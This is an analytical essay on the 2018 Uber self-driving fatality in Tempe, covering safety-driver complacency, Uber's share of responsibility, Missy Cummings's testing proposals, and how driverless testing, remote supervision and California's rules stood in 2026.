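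The safety driver chose to play a television show at work, which the limits of human attention do not easily explain. The stream also began before the car reached public roads, so boredom on that drive could not have prompted it.

Complacency carried over from earlier drives might have contributed to the safety driver's distraction. The NTSB described her longest look down as deliberate and her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, because complacency can lead someone to make a bad choice. But she had far more control over that choice than over whether her mind wandered, since a safety driver can leave her phone in her bag even if she may be unable to stay alert for a whole shift.

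Vasquez disputed that she was watching the show. Besides making a claim about the tablet that its data contradict, she said she was messaging Uber's base on Slack as part of her job, according to Green. If that is true, Uber bears more of the responsibility, because her work drew her eyes from the road. Green considers the question beside the point because he cares about why she felt comfortable looking away at all. But it matters for judging Vasquez, since doing her job is a much better excuse for looking down than watching television.

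If the police and the NTSB were right about the phone, Cummings's words "not being able to pay attention" describe Vasquez poorly, since she had not seriously tried. "To be expected" is more accurate, because Uber had already caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, and its infrequent checks had probably missed others. The known violators were a small minority. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe at the time of the crash, so even if all 18 had worked there, they would have been about 7 percent. Uber had good reason to expect that some driver would break the rule again, even though it had no particular reason to suspect Vasquez.

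Criticizing Vasquez is fair, but it doesn't reduce Uber's share of the responsibility. An employer might argue that it had banned phones, trained its staff and dismissed some offenders, and that adults are responsible for following rules. A former test driver for Waymo, another self-driving car company, similarly told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who can't stay alert for a few hours isn't a very good driver. But Uber knew that safety drivers broke the phone ban and that a distracted one could let the car kill someone, and it could have done more at little cost. Days after the crash, Goodall noted that eye-tracking systems were cheap and widely available and that several cars on sale already offered alertness monitoring. When Uber resumed testing that December, it added such monitoring, put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

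Uber's disciplinary records are stronger evidence on this point than the experiments on vigilance, because they show Uber's safety drivers repeatedly doing what Vasquez was accused of. The experiments measure how well people watch when they are asked to.

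## What she concluded about testing on public roads

After the Tempe crash, Cummings told The Drive that road testing shouldn't stop. In 2016, she had told a Senate committee that she supported it "enthusiastically". But she objected to how little companies had to prove before testing prototypes near pedestrians.

Cummings said in her 2016 testimony that the industry was substituting demonstrations for rigorous tests. Google had advertised 2 million miles without an accident, a distance that she said New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. She cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to be proven as safe as human drivers. The estimate is based on the US death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles of driving. A fleet with exactly that rate would have a 5 percent chance of covering 275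 million miles without a death.

No prototype can meet such a standard before it goes on the road, so Cummings wanted tests that would find problems faster than driving more miles does. She proposed that NHTSA lead a program to test "corner cases", the extreme conditions a car will sometimes meet. Her examples of known weaknesses included sudden downpours, out-of-date maps, and a police officer directing traffic by hand. She also wanted tests of how people and automation work together, including the safety driver's job. Her model was aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the test evidence before an airliner may land itself. She wanted companies to publish their data so outside experts could check it.

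She doubted that NHTSA had the staff for this. Two years later, according to Duke Today, she told congressional staff that the agency also lacked a mandate to write such rules with industry. She proposed a national consortium of universities, government and companies to set standards and enforce transparency.

### What a car should prove first

In the days after the crash, Cummings made more specific recommendations in NOVA Next's *The Self-Driving Uber Crash*: static and dynamic vision tests, a 25 mph limit on public roads, distinctive markings on the cars, and notice given to communities "as broadly as possible".

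She explained the vision tests in early 2025 on a podcast, Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*. In the static test, a developer shows the car's software images, which it must classify correctly with high probability. Only cars that pass go on to the dynamic test, which checks how well they detect moving objects. The scheme resembles the FAA's certification of aircraft designs. US carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes with recalls if the vehicles turn out to be dangerous.

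Judging by the Tempe crash, the dynamic test matters more. Still images of a person pushing a bicycle might have revealed that Uber's software struggled to classify one, but not that it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever the classification changed. A track test with a moving dummy could have exposed that, and Uber already had the dummies. If the test used the whole car, it could also have exposed the one-second hold on braking. Such a test catches only what its designers think to include, but a jaywalker with a bicycle is a fairly ordinary case.

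A speed limit protects people even from errors that no test has found. In Tempe, the safety driver had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking after Herzberg came into clear view. At 25 mph, with steady braking at 7 m/s², she would have had more than five. Even if she had not braked, a car going 25 mph would have hit Herzberg with only about 40 percent of the energy it would have had at 39 mph, the Uber car's speed at impact. But a developer who tests only on slow streets learns little about fast ones. Cummings's limit would have ruled out normal driving on that part of Mill Avenue, and she did not tell NOVA Next how a company could qualify to test on faster roads.

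Cummings wanted the markings and the notice because the technology was so experimental. A pedestrian who knows that a car is a prototype may wait for it to pass instead of trusting it to slow down. But markings would probably have done little for someone crossing at night, and they could encourage people to game the cars. Cummings herself had warned the Senate committee that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers would try to do this.

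She also told The Drive that regulators should make companies share test data with local authorities, so cities could decide when and how to allow more testing. Tempe would have learned much more from records of how often Uber's cars needed help, or of how many safety drivers Uber had caught using phones, than from a mileage total.

### A driver she did not trust

Cummings's position on California seems at odds with her research. In 2016, she agreed with a state ruling that required a human in the driver's seat. In March 2018, when California was about to allow cars without one, she hoped Herzberg's death would make the state reconsider. Yet she had argued for years that people can't reliably supervise automation.

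The two views are compatible if an unreliable safeguard is better than none but can't justify exposing the public to immature software. Cummings did not make that argument herself, but her reasons are consistent with it. She backed the 2016 rule "because of the lack of safety evidence", and she would have had little reason to ask for a speed limit and vision tests if she had thought a person at the wheel was enough protection.

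Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, suggests a way to quantify this in Brad Ideas' *Safety Drivers for Robocars*. He combines how often a car needs help with how often the safety driver fails to give it. Uber's cars reportedly needed help about every 13 miles, and Waymo had once reported a figure of 80,000 miles. The table applies two invented rates of safety-driver failure to those figures.

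| Car needs help every | Miles between uncaught errors, no safety driver | Safety driver misses 1 in 10 | Safety driver misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 miles | 13 | 130 | 1,300 |
| 80,000 miles | 80,000 | 800,000 | 8 million |

Most uncaught errors would not injure anyone, so these are not crash rates. The safety driver helps in both rows, which supports keeping one. But the weaker car goes only 1,300 miles between uncaught errors even with the better safety driver, while the stronger car goes 80,000 without one. In this example, the quality of the software matters more than the safety driver, as it must for Cummings's position to hold.

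People pay less attention as a car improves, so the miss rate doesn't stay fixed, which the table leaves out. Suppose Uber's car got ten times better and needed help every 130 miles, but its safety driver relaxed and began to miss one error in five instead of one in 100. Uncaught errors would then come every 650 miles, twice as often as before. Templeton calls this a possible "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make people complacent but still needs supervision.

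A company may also weaken other protections because it relies on the safety driver, as Uber did with its one-second delay in braking. Having a safety driver is better than having none only if the other safeguards stay in place.

### The case for more road testing and the case for no driver

Templeton accepts that safety drivers will sometimes fail, but he thinks developers can measure how often, on the road or in simulators. He argues that if car and driver together crash no more often than an ordinary motorist, testing puts the public at no more risk than pizza delivery does. This standard is clearer than "reliably enough", the phrase Cummings used about driver assistance in 2019. But Templeton concedes that it is hard to apply, and it requires a company to look for its drivers' failures, which Uber seldom did.

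He disagrees with Cummings more directly about testing off the road. He thinks a car that often needs help keeps its driver alert, so he doubts that developers should do much more track work before they start on public streets. The Tempe case weakens this argument. The safety driver there spent a third of her time looking down, even though the car needed help roughly once per lap of the 11.2-mile loop, if the 13-mile figure was right and applied there.

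Rajkumar, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told Scientific American that the technology could only truly improve through road testing, because simulation can't reproduce everything that happens on real streets. Cummings also wanted road tests, so his argument counts against a ban but not against her conditions. His objection to strict rules applies more directly to those conditions. In November 2019, Hawkins quoted him in *The world's first robot car death was the result of human error* as saying that other companies should not be punished for the bad behavior of Uber and its operator. Rajkumar expected overly restrictive federal rules to do more harm than good, since delaying safer cars also leads to deaths. The length of the delay depends on the rule. A test with a dummy on a closed track would delay a competent developer very little, while a permanent 25 mph limit could hold one back for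 years.

Waymo made much the same observation as Cummings and decided to remove the human role. Around 2014, Google gave self-driving cars to employees for their commutes and filmed them. It then replaced its plan for a car that a person would sometimes supervise with one for a slow car without pedals or a steering wheel, according to John Markoff's reporting, quoted in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (Axios) adds that volunteers often became distracted or tired even when Google had told them to pay attention.

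Taking out the driver solves the problem for a finished car, but a prototype must go through a stage when it can't drive safely alone. Waymo kept using trained safety drivers for that stage, and by October 2017 it was also testing cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel. Cummings and Waymo disagreed about when to take that step, because she did not think anyone had yet published the evidence to justify it.

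### What changed in practice and in law

Hawkins reported in *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update* that when Uber resumed testing with two people in each car, it used only two cars at first and kept them to 25 mph. The speed matched the limit Cummings proposed, though Uber adopted it only for the restart.

Other companies also had safety drivers work in pairs and often swap jobs, according to Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*. Companies usually limited a turn in the driver's seat to about two hours. Training typically lasted at least a month and included track sessions in which instructors made the car fail without warning, for instance by turning the wheel hard left. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, had a "no heroes" policy and told its safety drivers to take over early, whereas Uber had wanted its drivers to wait until a collision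 was imminent.

The two-hour limit probably doesn't prevent the loss of attention. Cummings told Duncombe in September 2026 that when her team measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving, on average it dropped after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves. She concluded that any car that relies on a person to step in needs a way to detect whether they are paying attention.

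Driver monitoring is a more direct remedy, and researchers have tried to make it detect more than a lowered head. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) compared the direction of a person's head with the positions of pedestrians and vehicles that the car had detected. Seven people acting as safety drivers completed 25 laps in Sydney, and the system rated attention as low in ten of those laps. The researchers saw attention decline as people got used to the car. But the software sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" by comparing them with each other, so it would have rated some as low however well people watched. This kind of monitoring also can't detect a hazard that the car has missed.

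In 2022, Waymo went beyond cameras and urged the industry to adopt a fatigue program with frequent breaks, self-assessments before, during and after each shift, and small tasks, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel, during long quiet periods.

Cummings told The Verge in November 2019 that companies treated safety drivers as little more than bodies in seats, there to generate miles. She said the drivers should be critical partners in testing, whose feedback could be very useful. She admitted that this would cost money and said that "no one that I know of is supporting safety drivers in this way". Her proposal fits her account of boredom, because people whose observations matter have a reason to keep watching. But giving feedback could take drivers' eyes off the road, as Uber's tablet could, so they would need to report by voice, after the drive or through a colleague.

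All of these practices were voluntary. When the NTSB published its findings that month, no federal law required developers to show that their cars were safe before testing them on public roads. NHTSA had invited companies to submit safety reports, but only 16 had done so, while more than 60 were testing in California alone. The NTSB asked for mandatory reports and continuing checks. In 2021 NHTSA began to require crash reports, but companies file those only after a crash has happened.

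California ended its requirement for a person in the car despite Cummings's objection, and Waymo soon had permission to test there without one. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, a company must still test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles, as Fredly (2026) explains in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Each test stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must also submit a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), seven kinds of change, such as a new level of automation, require a modified permit.

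The sequence fits Cummings's view that the safety driver should stay until the evidence supports removing them. The mileage minimums fit her views less well, since she had told the Senate that accumulating miles was not enough. Uber's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles on the Tempe loop alone, so the minimum for light vehicles would not have stopped them. The safety argument might have stopped them, because Uber would have had to explain who was checking its drivers.

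### Driverless cars and remote supervisors in 2026

Waymo now has much of the evidence that was missing in 2018. The strongest independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

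Waymo's own published figures are larger. In 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025, the company reports 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had. It also reports five crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 66.

On the 2025 podcast, Cummings rejected Waymo's claims, saying that its cars were not safer than human drivers and that a definitive comparison would take at least 250 million miles. The mileage objection is reasonable for deaths, which are rare. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in about 127 million Waymo miles, neither directly Waymo's fault, and a Waymo safety director agreed that this was too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. But less serious crashes are common enough to compare over far fewer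 miles, and the IIHS results for those crashes contradict her.

These results are good evidence for removing the safety driver from a mature self-driving car, at least on the kinds of streets Waymo uses, but they don't help in judging safety drivers. People were supervising in 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted as reportable. Federal rules don't require companies to disclose how many miles people supervise, so the study has no crash rate for supervised driving.

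Tesla removed its human monitors with much less public evidence. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin in mid-2025 with a monitor in the front seat of each car. The first rides without one came on 22 January 2026, according to *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026). A day later, Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* that cars full of monitors were accompanying the robotaxis. By June, Tesla said that unsupervised cars were available throughout its Austin service area, the Miami Herald reported. Cummings had said on the podcast that a Tesla would never work as a self-driving car, and the Austin service counts against that prediction. However, an IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions about their safety.

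Cummings's recent warnings are mostly about the remote operators who supervise self-driving cars. She told Duncombe that no car is truly self-driving, because these operators are "babysitting" all of them. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarizes her argument that, like drone operators, they can be bored when things are quiet and overwhelmed in an emergency. In one case, a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the delayed video showed a yellow light that had already turned red. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections. Cummings said they were waiting for their operators to respond.

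Remote assistants are only partly comparable to safety drivers. A remote assistant mostly responds to a car's requests for help, whereas the safety driver in Tempe had to catch an error that the car had not detected. Her position is closer to what Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls remote safety driving, in which a distant person must notice that the computer is misbehaving after a long period of inactivity. California's new rules also distinguish remote drivers, who need a dedicated permit, from remote assistants, who need only a valid driver's license, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

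Cummings wrote on LinkedIn that she wants companies that claim their cars are safe to disclose what this "human babysitting" involves. Senator Edward Markey asked for similar information in 2026. According to Futurism's *Assuming Control*, Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers may drive the cars but refused to tell him how often they take over, calling the figure a trade secret.
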